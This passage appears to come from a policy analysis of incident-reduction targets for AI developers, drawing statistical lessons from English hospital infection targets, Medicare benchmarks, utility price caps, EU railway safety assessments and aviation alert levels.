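It is harder to tell whether the programme has improved hospital care than whether its scoring is fair. It covers so much of the country's acute hospital sector that few comparable hospitals remain outside it, and a rise in scores could be due to other changes in the same years. The case for copying it in AI therefore rests mainly on how it calculates scores.

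### What happened under England's infection targets

England offers more evidence on results, but not a cleaner test. The health secretary's goal of halving MRSA infections by 2008 required a fall of roughly 20% a year, as Spiegelhalter noted. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Healthcare Associated Infections in Hospitals in England* (2009) reports a fall of 57%. Cases were still falling in 2010–11, when there were just under 1,500, 22% fewer than the year before, according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2011).

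In October 2007 the government set a target of a 30% cut in *C. difficile* cases by 2010–11. By 2014 reported cases had fallen 74% from their 2007–08 level, and NHS England gave most of the credit to the mandatory targets.

The targets probably helped. The Audit Office found that they had made these infections a priority for most hospital boards, and many staff thought that leadership from senior managers had mattered most. But the government had also run a hand-washing campaign, passed legislation with inspection powers, and sent improvement teams to 154 trusts. Among patients over 65, *C. difficile* reports had peaked in 2006, the year before there was a national target. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the fall the targets caused.

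The national totals were large enough that chance mattered little. Results for individual trusts varied far more, and some of that variation must have been due to chance. When the country beat its goal, a quarter of trusts cut their MRSA infections by over 80%, while 12% saw them rise.

The fines did not allow for this. Under the 2008–09 contract described by Walker and colleagues, a trust with at least 200 *C. difficile* cases in either year lost 0.2% of its revenue for every percentage point by which it missed its target, up to 2%. A trust might expect 200 cases in the baseline year and then truly cut its risk by 11%, about the annual pace needed for a 30% reduction in three years. Even if cases were independent, the gap between its count and its target would have a standard deviation of about 18 cases, or 9 percentage points. One standard deviation of bad luck would cost it about 1.8%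 of its revenue, close to the 2% maximum. Infections spread from patient to patient, so the real variation would be larger.

### Developers with few incidents

Percentages stop making sense when the counts are very small. If a developer has an underlying rate of one incident a year, the Poisson formula gives the probability of a year with none:

P(0) = e^(−1) × 1^0 / 0! = e^(−1) ≈ 0.37.

A developer that averages one incident a year, with incidents occurring independently and at a constant rate, will record none in about 37% of years. If the target is a 10% cut from the previous year's count, a year with no incidents sets the next year's limit at zero. A year with one incident sets it at 0.9, which also allows none. In both cases the developer has a 63% chance of missing the target without having become any less safe.

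English hospitals have faced limits like these. In 2011–12 Princess Alexandra Hospital in Essex had one MRSA case of the kind the limits covered, and its limit for the following year was one, according to *Demanding MRSA target for Princess Alexandra* in HSJ, a magazine for health managers. If its true average was one case a year, it had a 26% chance of exceeding that limit. HSJ also reported that the next year another trust, Aintree, had three cases against a limit of two and took the third to a regional appeals process.

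The rules for small counts changed several times, and England never seems to have had a general exemption:

| Target | Treatment of trusts with few cases |
|---|---|
| MRSA, to March 2008 | Only trusts with more than 12 cases had to plan for a 60% cut |
| *C. difficile* fines, 2008–09 | A separate penalty formula if both years had fewer than 200 cases |
| *C. difficile*, 2014–15 and 2015–16 | Specialist trusts had to have one case fewer than before |
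| *C. difficile* and three other infections, 2026–27 | No exemption in the published method; limits can be zero |

The MRSA rule came closest. A cut of 60% is also much easier to detect than one of 10%, requiring about 24 baseline cases instead of nearly 1,200 by the formula used earlier. The separate formula for *C. difficile* fines offered little protection. Medical Xpress reported that, in the worst case, a trust could be heavily penalised for a single case too many. Under the 2015–16 rule, six specialist trusts, including a children's hospital and an eye hospital, had a limit of zero.

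The current rule is the harshest of these for a small trust. NHS England's *NHS Standard Contract 2026/27* (2026) sets each limit at last year's limit or 10% below last year's cases, whichever is lower, rounded down to a whole number. Rounding turns a 10% cut into a cut of one whole case for any trust with ten cases or fewer, so a trust with four must cut its cases by 25%. Airedale, a general hospital trust in Yorkshire, has a limit of 50 for *C. difficile* but zero for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, another bacterium. The limit can never rise under this formula, so a limit of zero is permanent. A trust with a long-run average of one case a year has a 74% chance of falling to a limit of zero after one year and a 93% chance after two. Once there, it will exceed the limit in 63% of years.

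A limit that only goes down is also a problem for larger organisations, because it ends up based on their luckiest year. Suppose an AI developer averages 20 incidents a year, and its underlying rate stays the same for five years under the same formula. Its limit is then 10% below the lowest of the five yearly counts. If it now cuts its underlying rate by a quarter, it still has about a 60% chance of exceeding the limit. NHS England is considering other approaches for 2027–28.

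An exemption for small counts would prevent most of this, but it shouldn't depend on the observed count. If the regulator exempted every developer that reported 12 incidents or fewer, a developer with an underlying count of 12 would still be covered in about 42% of years, purely by chance. An exemption based on the number of uses would be steadier. With a sector average of 2.0 incidents per million uses, the regulator could, for example, exempt developers with fewer than 10 million uses, where an average model would cause fewer than 20 incidents. Medicare's minimum of 100 questionnaires is similarly based on the amount of data rather than the result.

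Exempt developers would still need other scrutiny, because a single incident can be a disaster. By 2013–14 the English trust with the most MRSA cases assigned to it had only 13, according to *20 Highest Ranked Acute Trusts for MRSA Bacteraemia Numbers*. That trust had 8 the next year, a fall that chance and regression to the mean could easily explain. From April 2013 trusts had to investigate how every case had happened, as Birmingham City Observatory's *MRSA bacteraemia case counts and rates of community onset* describes.

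The 2014 changes for *C. difficile* went in the same direction. NHS England reduced the fine for each case above the limit from £50,000 to £10,000, and let the bodies that pay for hospital care disregard cases in which the hospital had done nothing wrong. In NHS England's example, a trust with a limit of 25 reports 30 cases but pays no fine, because only 20 involve lapses in care. This system depends on honest and competent review, but when cases are this few, a regulator can learn far more from it than from a percentage.

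### How long the baseline should be

Averaging several years of counts reduces the bias from a lucky or unlucky baseline, as the earlier three-year example showed, but it reduces the total noise much less. For a developer expecting 20 incidents a year, the difference between the new count and 90% of the baseline has a standard deviation of 6.0 with a one-year baseline and 5.0 with a three-year one. A longer baseline could never bring it below 4.5, because the new year's count would be just as noisy. The chance that a developer passes without any underlying improvement falls only from 37% to 35%. Comparing a three-year average with the average of the previous three years works better, reducing the standard deviation to 3.5 and the chance to 28%, but it requires six years of data, and a model may last only one year.

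A long baseline also lags behind the current rate when that rate is falling. If a developer's underlying rate has fallen by 10% a year and is now 20, its expected counts over the last three years were 24.7, 22.2 and 20, which average 22.3. A 10% cut from that average gives a limit of 20.1, which the developer could meet without improving further. Because the average reflects the rate about a year ago, the regulator would have to require two years' improvement, or 19%, to bring the limit down to about 18, which is 10% below the current rate.

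A short measurement period can make results unstable. According to the National Audit Office, the government judged the MRSA target on April to June 2008 alone, measured against an average quarter of the baseline year, 2003–04. HSJ reported that the Liberal Democrats, then in opposition, compared full years instead and claimed that nearly two-thirds of trusts had missed the target. For a falling national total, a late quarter gives a more current but less stable picture than a full year. For a single hospital, a quarter is far too short. *Are There Better Methods of Monitoring MRSA Control than Bacteraemia Surveillance?* shows that two months with only three cases and one case strongly influenced one estimate of the trend. In the same data, counting MRSA in all clinical samples gave much clearer evidence of the earlier rise than counting bloodstream infections. An AI regulator might likewise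 learn more from a broad count of minor incidents than from years of counting serious ones, provided the two rise and fall together.

The regulator must also decide whether to keep one baseline year for the whole programme or move it forward annually. A fixed baseline stops chance variation in each year's results from changing the next year's limit, but chance variation in the first year then affects every later limit. If a developer with an underlying count of 20 reports 14 in the baseline year by chance, its limits for the next three years will be 12.6, 11.3 and 10.2, whatever it reports later. The case for averaging several years, or for using a shrinkage estimate, is therefore strongest when the baseline is fixed.

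A fixed baseline can also become outdated before anyone has had time to act. One trust in north-east England had to reduce its MRSA cases to 27 in 2007–08, 60% below its 2003–04 count. *Impact of universal screening on MRSA bacteremias* reports that its cases had risen to a peak of 75 in 2005–06, so it then needed a 64% cut in two years.

The longer a baseline stays in place, the more it matters whether the target is a count or a rate. The UK's current plan on antibiotic resistance sets a target of no increase in one large group of bloodstream infections between 2019–20 and 2029. NHS England's preliminary projections suggest that an ageing population could make this equivalent to a 17% reduction. Use of AI products can grow much faster than a population ages. If use of a developer's products doubled, the developer would have to halve its incident rate to keep the number of incidents from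 rising, and cut the rate by 55% to reduce the number by 10%.

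## How resetting targets discourages improvement

An organisation that expects this year's result to set next year's target has a reason to improve less than it could. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A developer can therefore distort a baseline on purpose, in addition to the distortion from luck that earlier sections explained.

Suppose a developer reported 20 incidents last year and must cut its count by 10% a year or pay a fine of $10 million. Use of its systems is constant, and the count doesn't vary by chance. The developer knows of two fixes that would each prevent two incidents a year, and it doesn't expect to find others soon.

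| Plan | Year 1 limit | Year 1 count | Year 2 limit | Year 2 count | Total incidents | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fixes in year 1 | 18 | 16 | 14.4 | 16 | 32 | $10 million |
| One fix each year | 18 | 18 | 16.2 | 16 | 34 | none |

The developer passes in year 1 under either plan. If it looks ahead, it holds back the second fix for a year, which avoids the fine but lets two more incidents happen.

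### Weitzman's model

The idea came from Soviet planning. According to Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, planners raised a factory's targets for later years if it met or exceeded its plan, which weakened the manager's incentive to produce more. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) models an enterprise that plans over many periods and weighs the reward for a good result now against the harder targets that follow.

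A simple version for incidents gives the developer a reward b for each incident below its limit L and charges it b for each one above. If N is its count, next year's limit is

L(t+1) = L(t) − q × [L(t) − N(t)],

where q is the share of this year's outperformance that the regulator builds into the next limit. (Subtracting a fixed number each year as well would not change the incentive.) Preventing one more incident this year earns b. It also lowers next year's limit by q, the following year's by q(1 − q), and so on. If the developer discounts the future at an interest rate i, those lower limits cost it b × q/(i + q), so it keeps

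b × i / (i + q).

At an interest rate of 10%, a developer keeps 9% of the reward under a full reset (q = 1) and 17% under a half reset. It would keep 18% under a rule that set each limit 10% below the previous year's count. These percentages are the same whether a fix works for one year or lasts indefinitely.

The ratchet therefore weakens a graded reward, but the developer still gains something from each incident it prevents. The pass-or-fail fine in the two-year example is worse because it discourages the second fix. Going below 18 earns the developer nothing in year 1 and costs it $10 million in year 2.

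Weitzman's enterprise knows in advance how its targets will change. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, objected that planners usually don't commit to future targets in this way. In their two-period model, the planner doesn't know how productive the firm is, and a good first result can reveal that it is highly productive. To persuade a productive firm to reveal this, the planner may have to offer a larger first-period bonus than would be sensible if there were no second period. Tirole and Laffont (1988) studied a similar relationship in which the firm's measured performance depends on both its ability and its effort, and outsiders can't observe its effort. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty telling whether a low incident count reflected a developer's ability or its effort.

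### Medicare's accountable care organisations

American health care provides some of the best evidence that organisations respond to resets. Since 2012, doctors and hospitals have been able to form accountable care organisations (ACOs), which share in the savings they make for Medicare. Medicare still pays for each service, but it also sets a benchmark for average spending per patient. An ACO on the basic contract that spends far enough below its benchmark receives up to half of the difference, depending on its quality score.

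*Participation and Spending in the Medicare Shared Savings Program* (Cappello, 2025) describes how Medicare calculates the benchmark. For an ACO that joined in 2015, the first benchmark was a weighted average of spending in 2012, 2013 and 2014, with weights of 10%, 30% and 60%. The second, which applied from 2018 to 2020, was the simple average of spending in 2015, 2016 and 2017. Saving a dollar per patient in 2015 could earn the ACO 50 cents that year, but it also lowered the benchmark by a third of a dollar in each year from 2018 to 2020. Before discounting and other adjustments, the lower benchmark would cost the ACO 50 cents in lost bonuses, so the ACO would gain only by getting the money earlier.

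From 2019, new agreements lasted five years, and only the last three counted towards the next benchmark. Cappello tested for a ratchet effect by comparing each ACO's savings in the two years that did not count with its savings in other years. The analysis used 4,519 yearly results and allowed for changes common to all ACOs. Savings were 0.94 percentage points higher in the years that did not count, about 40% of the average savings rate of 2.3%.

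This is fairly strong evidence, though it comes from a job-market paper that has not been peer reviewed. The effect is much smaller, 0.34 points, without the adjustment for permanent differences between ACOs. The savings rate depends on the benchmark as well as on spending, and the free years always came just after a reset. If the new benchmarks were unusually generous, savings would have looked higher without any change in behaviour.

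Cappello found an even larger difference, 1.8 points, for ACOs that had extended a three-year agreement by a year, which left their first year out of the next benchmark. That result is harder to interpret because ACOs requested the extension when they renewed, and some may have done so because an unusually cheap first year would have lowered their benchmark. That would be gaming the reset, but it wouldn't show that any ACO had delayed savings.

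The five-year agreements also made the incentive worse in the years that count toward the next benchmark. A dollar saved in one of those years lowers that benchmark by a third of a dollar for five years instead of three. On the same simple assumptions, the ACO earns 50 cents from the saving and later loses 83 cents.

### Price caps for utilities

Regulators of electricity and gas networks have long tried to limit the ratchet effect by resetting prices less often. Under a price cap, the regulator fixes a company's maximum prices for several years. If the company cuts its costs in that period, it keeps some or all of the savings until the next review, when the regulator uses the lower costs to set lower prices. CEPA's *Review of the RIIO framework and RIIO-1 performance* (2018), a consultancy's study of British network regulation, describes price control as a "repeated game" in which customers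 receive part of the benefit only in later rounds.

The current British controls for electricity transmission and the gas networks run for five years, from April 2026 to March 2031, according to Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025). Companies share gains and losses with their customers during the period. Oxera (2025), another consultancy, puts the companies' share at 39% for gas transmission and 50% for gas distribution. A gas distributor that spends £1 million less than its allowance therefore keeps about £500,000, and it bears the same share of an overspend.

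Di Tella and Dyck (2008), in *Cost Reductions, Cost Padding, and Stock Market Prices*, studied electricity distributors in Chile after the government introduced price caps. Costs fell overall as a share of revenue, but the strong reductions early in each cycle reversed every four years, at the time of the regulatory reviews.

Share prices support the suspicion that this was deliberate. When a company reported higher costs than a simple forecast predicted, its shares usually did worse, but during review periods they did better, presumably because investors expected the regulator to allow higher prices. Both the study's cost measure and its share-price test rely on reported costs, so companies may have changed their accounts more than their operations. The effects also became smaller over time. Even so, the timing is hard to explain without some strategic behaviour, and the overall fall in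 costs suggests that price caps can work despite it.

### Four remedies and their costs

The remedies differ in how much of an improvement's value the developer keeps. The table compares each rule with one under which the improvement never affects the limit, assuming a fixed reward for each incident below the limit, a permanent improvement and a 10% interest rate.

| Rule | Share of the reward the developer keeps |
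|---|---|
| Full reset every year | 9% |
| Half reset every year | 17% |
| Full reset every five years, improvement made in the first year | 38% |
| Full reset every five years, improvement made in the last year | 9% |
| Half reset every five years, improvement made in the first year | 55% |
| Schedule fixed in advance, or a limit based only on rivals | 100% |

A schedule fixed in advance removes the ratchet completely, as long as everyone believes the regulator will keep to it. Its main drawback is forecasting error. MedPAC's *Benchmark incentives for accountable care organizations* (2021), a presentation by Medicare's payment advisers, warned that resets could penalise ACOs that saved money and asked whether to develop administratively set benchmark updates. Medicare later adopted a growth rate projected in advance, partly to stop the ratchet, but health spending then grew faster than projected.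 NAACOS's *Flawed Benchmark Policy Taxes Accountable Care's Most Successful Providers* (2026) claims that the error could cost ACOs more than $700 million in lost bonuses for 2025. NAACOS represents ACOs and has an interest in a high figure, but the forecasting error is real. AI incidents would be even harder to forecast, because new uses of the technology can appear within months.

Regulators also find it hard to keep such promises. If every developer finished far below the schedule, legislators would want to tighten it, and once developers expected that, the ratchet effect would return. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* notes that British regulatory contracts are unusually long but typically last no more than five to seven years, and that renegotiation that benefits both sides is difficult to ban.

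If resets are further apart, the regulator only has to promise to hold the target until the next one, but customers wait longer to benefit from improvements. Ofgem (2010) considered lengthening parts of its price controls when it looked for ways to make companies deliver efficiently over the long term. When the new target is based on the final year before a reset, longer gaps also give companies more reason to delay improvements until that year is over. Suppose a developer averages 20 incidents a year and has a fix that would prevent 5 of them. Its limit for the next five years will be 10% below its count in the final year of the current period. If it makes the fix at the start of that final year, the limit will be 13.5. If it waits until the year is over, the limit will be 18. Basing the limit on the average of all the years in the current period would remove most of the incentive to wait,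 but the baseline would be further out of date.

Partial resets let the developer keep some of its gain after the review. Medicare now adds part of an ACO's earlier savings back into its new benchmark, up to a cap, according to *Reforming MSSP*, an online commentary on the programme. But a partial reset also sets a looser limit than a full one. If a developer cuts its incidents from 20 to 15 and the regulator moves the baseline only halfway, to 17.5, incidents can rise again to 17 and still be below the baseline. Such a rise might be acceptable in hospital spending, but it is harder to defend in a count of people harmed.

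The fourth remedy is yardstick competition, which bases each firm's target on its rivals' results. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed paying a regulated monopoly a price that depends on the costs of identical firms. The monopoly's own savings then don't lower its price, and in the model every firm cuts costs to the socially efficient level. The method also works for firms that differ, if the regulator can observe the differences.

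If a developer's limit is based on a group average that includes its own result, the developer lowers its own limit by improving. For example, if the limit for five AI developers is 10% below the average of all five, each incident a developer prevents lowers its own limit by 0.18 incidents. The regulator can avoid this by averaging only the other four developers' results.

Medicare tried to weaken the ratchet by blending the benchmark of each accountable care organisation (ACO) with average spending in its region, but the formula missed some differences between ACOs. An ACO that was already cheaper than its region could then earn a bonus without saving anything more. Cappello found that, once the adjustment applied, ACOs that gained from it had about 70% lower odds of leaving the programme than those that lost. Using his model, he estimates that removing an ACO's own spending from its benchmark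 would save Medicare $104 per person, while removing the regional blending would save $48. He proposes giving the upward adjustment only to ACOs that also beat their own benchmark.

Yardstick competition could also penalise AI developers for sharing safety fixes. If one developer shares a fix that prevents two incidents a year at each of its rivals, the rivals' average falls by 2, which lowers the developer's own limit by 1.8.

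### Delayed fixes and poor baseline models

None of these studies looked at AI developers, so applying the argument to them is an inference. If it does apply, developers would most likely delay a fix until after a reset or deliberately start from a poor baseline.

Developers could easily delay improvements. Suppose a developer with 20 incidents a year finishes a filter on 1 October that will cut its rate by a quarter. Switching it on immediately would prevent about 1.25 incidents by the end of the year, but would also lower next year's limit by about 1.1. By October the developer knows most of its count for the year, and if it has already exceeded its limit or is far below it, waiting until January would bring no extra penalty under the rule. It could easily describe the delay as extra testing, and sometimes that would be true. A regulator with access to internal records could compare the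 date when a fix passed its tests with the date when users received it.

A poor baseline would matter more under the invented test rule, in which each new model must give a fifth fewer harmful answers than the last. Suppose a developer's first model gives 60 harmful answers to the 2,000 prompts with a filter and 90 without it. If the developer submits the first model with the filter, a second model that is no safer has about an 11% chance of passing. If it leaves the filter out of the first model and adds it to the second, that chance rises to about 87%. If it passed, the developer would have met the target with work it had already done, after exposing the first model's users to 50% more harmful answers.

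Medicare's accountable care organisations (ACOs) offer a partial parallel. McNulty reports in *Less-Efficient ACOs Entering Medicare Shared Savings Program More Likely to Earn Bonuses* that ACOs that joined with higher spending were significantly more likely to earn bonuses, and that the gap persisted after the regional adjustment began in 2017. This shows that a bad starting point can help an organisation earn a bonus, but not that anyone overspent on purpose, since inefficient organisations have more to cut.

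Frequent releases would also strengthen the ratchet effect. If each model became the baseline for the next, a developer that replaced its model every six months would keep about 5% of a graded reward, compared with 9% under an annual reset. A regulator could instead hold every model released in a two-year period to the same baseline, preferably the sector average.

### Competition, reputation and liability

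Developers have reasons beyond a regulator's target to make their models safer. Business customers may avoid a model that leaks data, and injured people may sue. In the two-year example, the developer avoids a $10 million fine by allowing two extra incidents. If each incident cost it more than $5 million in lost sales and legal claims, it would make both fixes at once. Doubling the fine would raise that threshold to $10 million per incident, so a heavier penalty would make delay more attractive.

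Some experimental evidence supports the idea that competition weakens the ratchet effect. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) studied workers who expected firms to respond to higher output by demanding more or cutting pay. The ratchet effect was substantial without labour market competition but almost disappeared when competition was introduced, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. However, workers in a competitive market can leave an employer that raises its demands, while an AI developer can't change regulators without leaving the jurisdiction. Competition for customers therefore wouldn't protect the developer from a harder target in the same way.

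Competition also rewards only the kinds of safety that customers notice and care about. A company that buys a coding assistant will quickly notice if it deletes files, but may never learn that the same model helped a stranger commit fraud. California keeps individual incident reports confidential, which makes such harms even less likely to affect sales. The ratchet effect is therefore probably weakest for failures that hurt paying customers and strongest for harm to third parties, where a regulator has most reason to intervene.

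## Safety targets in railways, aviation and road traffic

European railways have had legally binding safety targets since 2010. A country that misses one has to explain the result and, in the worst case, submit an improvement plan, but it is not fined. *Ex-post evaluation CSM CST*, a review by the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) of its own assessment method, notes that road, air and sea transport have no legally binding targets and rely on policy goals.

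### The European railway method

The EU introduced the targets when it opened national rail markets to competition, partly to reassure the public that inexperienced operators would not make trains more dangerous. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 June 2009* (2009/460/EC) sets out the method. It covers passengers, staff, level-crossing users, trespassers, others such as bystanders, and society as a whole. For each group, it adds the deaths in significant accidents to a tenth of the serious injuries, and usually divides the total by the distance trains travelled.

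Each country has a national reference value for each group, which is the highest rate the method tolerates. The reference value is a weighted average of the country's own past rates, currently those for 2004 to 2009. If x(i) is the rate in year i and A is the plain average of all the years, the weight of each year is

w(i) = 1 / |x(i) − A|,

where any difference smaller than 1% of A counts as 1% of A. The reference value is then the sum of w(i) × x(i) divided by the sum of the weights. ERA calculates a second weighted average, for the latest five years, in the same way.

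The weighting greatly reduces the effect of unusual years. If a country has casualties in only one year out of five, the weighted average is a seventeenth of that year's rate, whereas a plain average would be a fifth. Luxembourg's passenger figures in ERA's *Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2023) fit this pattern. The rate in 2021 was 13.56 per billion passenger train-kilometres, and the five-year average was 0.80, which is what the formula gives if the other four years had no casualties. The weighting suits a test for general deterioration, but it would be a poor choice for AI if the main worry is a rare catastrophe.

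The formula can also make the result depend mostly on one year. With five yearly rates of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18, the middle year's rate equals the average, so that year gets 83% of the total weight.

The assessment has four steps:

1. The country passes if either its latest yearly rate or its five-year average is no higher than the reference value.
2. If both are higher, it still passes if the five-year average is within a tolerance band of 20% above the reference value. If it isn't, ERA asks the national safety authority about the worst single accident of the recent years. ERA removes that accident if it was more severe than any in the baseline years, and checks the average again.
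3. If the country still fails, ERA checks whether this is its first failure at step 2 in three years.
4. ERA also checks whether the number of significant accidents per train-kilometre has risen by more than chance would explain, using an upper limit from the Poisson distribution.

A country that passes both of the last two checks has "acceptable" performance. If it fails one, the verdict is "possible deterioration", and the country must send the Commission a report on the likely causes. If it fails both, the verdict is "probable deterioration", and the country must send the report and, if appropriate, a plan to improve safety.

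None of this requires a country to improve. The EU set a common ceiling for all countries at the lower of ten times the European average and the highest national reference value. But no country's reference value exceeds ten times the average, so the ceiling has no effect in practice and does not push the least safe railways to catch up.

### An invented country in four steps

Suppose a country's trains travel 100 million kilometres every year, so that ERA can compare yearly casualties at its level crossings directly. In the six baseline years, the country had 10, 12, 11, 9, 30 and 12 weighted casualties. A collision with a coach accounted for 18 of the 30 in the fifth year. The plain average is 14, but the weighted average, which is the reference value, is 11.8. The tolerance band extends to 14.2.

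In the latest five years the country had 15, 16, 14, 40 and 18 casualties. Another coach collision accounted for 25 of the 40.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Latest year or average within the reference value | 18 and 17.6, against 11.8 | Fails |
| 2. Average within the tolerance band | 17.6 against 14.2; 15.5 after removing the coach collision | Fails |
| 3. First failure in three years | It also failed last year | Fails |
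| 4. No significant rise in accidents | 29 accidents, against a usual 25 and an upper limit of 33 | Passes |

The result is "possible deterioration", so the country has to write a report. (The 33 assumes a 95% confidence level for the Poisson limit, as the decision doesn't specify one.) With 36 accidents, the country would also have needed a plan. If it had not failed the year before, it would have received no criticism, even though casualties outside the two coach collisions had risen by about 42%.

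The method is also slow. Suppose a country's casualties have matched its reference value for years and then rise by half in January 2021. The five-year average would not exceed the tolerance band until it included the 2023 data, and ERA has until 31 March 2025 to publish that assessment. The country would still pass step 3, so the Commission would not ask for an explanation until 2026 unless accidents had also become significantly more frequent.

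### Which countries fail

ERA's 2023 assessment covers 25 EU countries and Norway up to 2021. It found no probable deterioration, but possible deterioration in five cases: staff in Slovakia, and other people in Slovakia, Czechia, Germany and Portugal. These results are too old to show how safe each railway is now, but they do show how much a verdict depends on the baseline. The table gives some of the staff results, in weighted casualties per billion train-kilometres.

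| Country | Reference value | 2021 | Five-year average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 53.09 | 27.97 | 29.53 | Passes at step 1 |
| Romania | 22.30 | 40.07 | 23.87 | Passes at step 2 |
| Slovakia | 2.71 | 43.21 | 19.78 | Fails |
| Sweden | 2.86 | 0 | 9.32 | Passes at step 1 |

Portugal had the highest five-year average of the four countries, yet passed most easily because its past record was the worst. Slovakia's average was lower than Romania's, but its reference value was the lowest in Europe. Slovakia's average was seven times that value, so its staff may really have become less safe, but a country with such a low reference value can fail after very few casualties.

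Sweden passed because it had no staff casualties in 2021, although its five-year average was more than three times its reference value. Belgium, Spain and the Netherlands passed in the "other people" category in the same way. Three more cases passed only because of the tolerance band: Romanian staff, level-crossing users in Bulgaria and trespassers in Italy.

ERA's first criticism is that groups with few casualties are more likely to fail. EU railways had 750 accidental deaths in 2024, 65.6% of them trespassers, according to Railway News' *EU Railway Fatalities Drop*. The remaining deaths, spread over 25 countries and the other four groups of people, average fewer than three for each group in each country.

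If a country's underlying rate exactly equals its reference value, a plain five-year average will exceed the tolerance band by chance about 2% of the time when the expected number of casualties is 20 a year, and about 21% of the time when it is two. Real casualties come in clusters, which makes such false alarms more likely. Small numbers can also hide a real deterioration. If the reference value corresponds to two casualties a year and the true level has risen to three, there is still a 42% chance that the latest year will have two or fewer, in which case the country will pass at the first step.

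Changes in record-keeping probably caused some of the failures too. According to ERA, countries underreported casualties in the category of other people in some of the baseline years, and older statistics did not count this group separately, so officials had to infer its reference values. A country's safety record could therefore appear to worsen only because it now counts casualties more carefully.

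### Outdated reference values

ERA also criticises the reference values for being too old. Railways have become much safer since 2004–2009, so a country can improve a lot, then get worse for several years, and still be well below its reference value. Poland's reference value for passengers was 116.13 per billion passenger train-kilometres, and its average for 2017–2021 was 7.72. The rate could rise to fifteen times that average before it reached the limit.

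To show how much the baseline matters, ERA repeated its 2020 assessment with hypothetical reference values from 2013–2017. There were 11 failures at step 2 with the actual values and 31 with the newer ones, and only three cases failed with both. ERA takes this as evidence that the old values distort the results.

That is a fair conclusion, but the simulation doesn't show that the newer verdicts would be right. Of the 31 failures, 24 concerned passengers and staff, whose low casualty numbers make chance failures likely. ERA measures passenger safety in two ways, so some countries may appear twice, and under the actual rules a country only needs to pass one of them. ERA itself warned in 2023 that newer and generally lower reference values would make the low-count problem more relevant. The two sets of data also overlapped by four years, which makes the comparison harder to interpret as a test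 of recent change.

ERA recommends updating the reference values automatically every year, for example by using the six years before the five under assessment. This would catch a country that had improved and then deteriorated, but it would miss slow deterioration. If a country's rate rose by 3% a year, its five-year average would always be about 18% above the average for the previous six years, which is inside the tolerance band. After 20 years the rate would be 80% higher, and the country would never have failed the assessment. Annual updates would also introduce a ratchet effect. If the EU allowed reference values to fall but never to rise, each country's limit would end up reflecting its luckiest years, as happened with English hospitals.

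The values remain unchanged. ERA's *Report Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2025), which covers 2019–2023, still used the set based on 2004–2009. The page for the 2026 report refers readers to the evaluation and lists outdated reference values among the method's known weaknesses.

### What governments do after a failure

Between 2014 and 2019, countries should have sent the Commission an explanation on 31 occasions. ERA could find only 17 of these reports, and some of the others may never have been written. In about three-quarters of the 17, the country attributed at least part of the result to the method, and in 59% it concluded that safety had not really deteriorated. Some reports were only a page long. Many described safety measures, but governments had often begun these before the assessment and for other reasons.

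ERA interviewed five countries, and only one said that a bad result had led to more money for railway safety. In the accompanying questionnaire, four of the five agreed that the method was accurate, even though many official reports blamed it.

The method is also cheap. ERA puts its annual cost well below €100,000, excluding the collection of data that governments would probably gather anyway. ERA values each railway death at €3.3 million, so preventing one death every 33 years would cover the cost. Nobody has shown that the method does even that, but many countries told ERA that they use the results as one of several inputs to safety planning.

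The light consequences are easier to defend than the weak follow-up. With so many failures due to chance, automatic fines would punish countries for bad luck, whereas a request for an explanation lets each government show what happened. But the request is of little use if nobody notices a missing explanation. An AI regulator overseeing a handful of developers could at least make sure it received every report.

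### Assessing individual operators

The EU also plans to assess each railway operator's safety level and safety performance using a common method. Operators would report incidents through a shared system, which would let ERA calculate results for each company and each country. ERA expects this to be faster and more detailed than the national assessment, and wants it to identify improvements as well as deteriorations. In March 2023 it was still a plan, and ERA was calling for it to be implemented quickly.

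Dividing national figures between companies would make the counts even smaller, so the operator method could not rely on deaths and serious injuries alone. ERA's evaluation mentions analysing precursors, which are events, such as near misses, that can lead to an accident. Precursors are more frequent than accidents, so they would give a more precise rate, but companies would have to report them honestly. In an earlier ERA consultation, respondents listed gaming and a disincentive to report among the risks of safety targets.

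### Aviation targets and alert levels

Aviation authorities often set alert levels alongside their improvement targets to warn of abnormally bad results. *Alert levels calculation*, a guide from the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), bases these levels on the average and standard deviation of the rates in the preceding period. The three levels for the new period are one, two and three standard deviations above that average.

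In ICAO's example, the rates for 2012 to 2015 were 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The average is 3.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the alert lines for 2016 are 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5. If the authority also wants a 5% improvement on the earlier average, the target is 2.85. A result of 3.2 would miss the target without reaching any alert line. A year can also meet the target but trigger an alert if the authority monitors monthly rates against the same lines. Eleven months at 2.6 and one at 4.6 average about 2.77, which meets the target, but the month at 4.6 is above the highest line and needs an investigation.

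The target shows whether safety has improved as much as the authority wanted, while the alert shows whether something unusual may have gone wrong. The table compares them for a single yearly result, assuming results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Real change in the underlying rate | Meets the 5% target | Above 3.5 | Above 4.0 | Above 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 5% | 50% | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
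| No change | 38% | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Rises by 10% | 18% | 34% | 8% | 0.8% |
| Rises by 50% | under 0.1% | 98% | 84% | 50% |

An authority that investigated every missed target would do so in 62% of years in which nothing had changed. With an alert set at two standard deviations, it would investigate in about 2% of those years. The alert would usually catch a rise of 50% but miss most rises of 10%. An alert level is therefore a much better trigger for an inspection than a missed target, but it can't show that an operator has made modest progress.

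The percentages are also correct only if the authority knows the true average and standard deviation, which it can't determine from four results. If the four rates in ICAO's example came from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 0.3 to 2.2. The correct value for the highest alert line could then be anywhere between 4 and 9.5, even if the average were exactly right. Monthly rates would give the authority more results, although each would be noisier.

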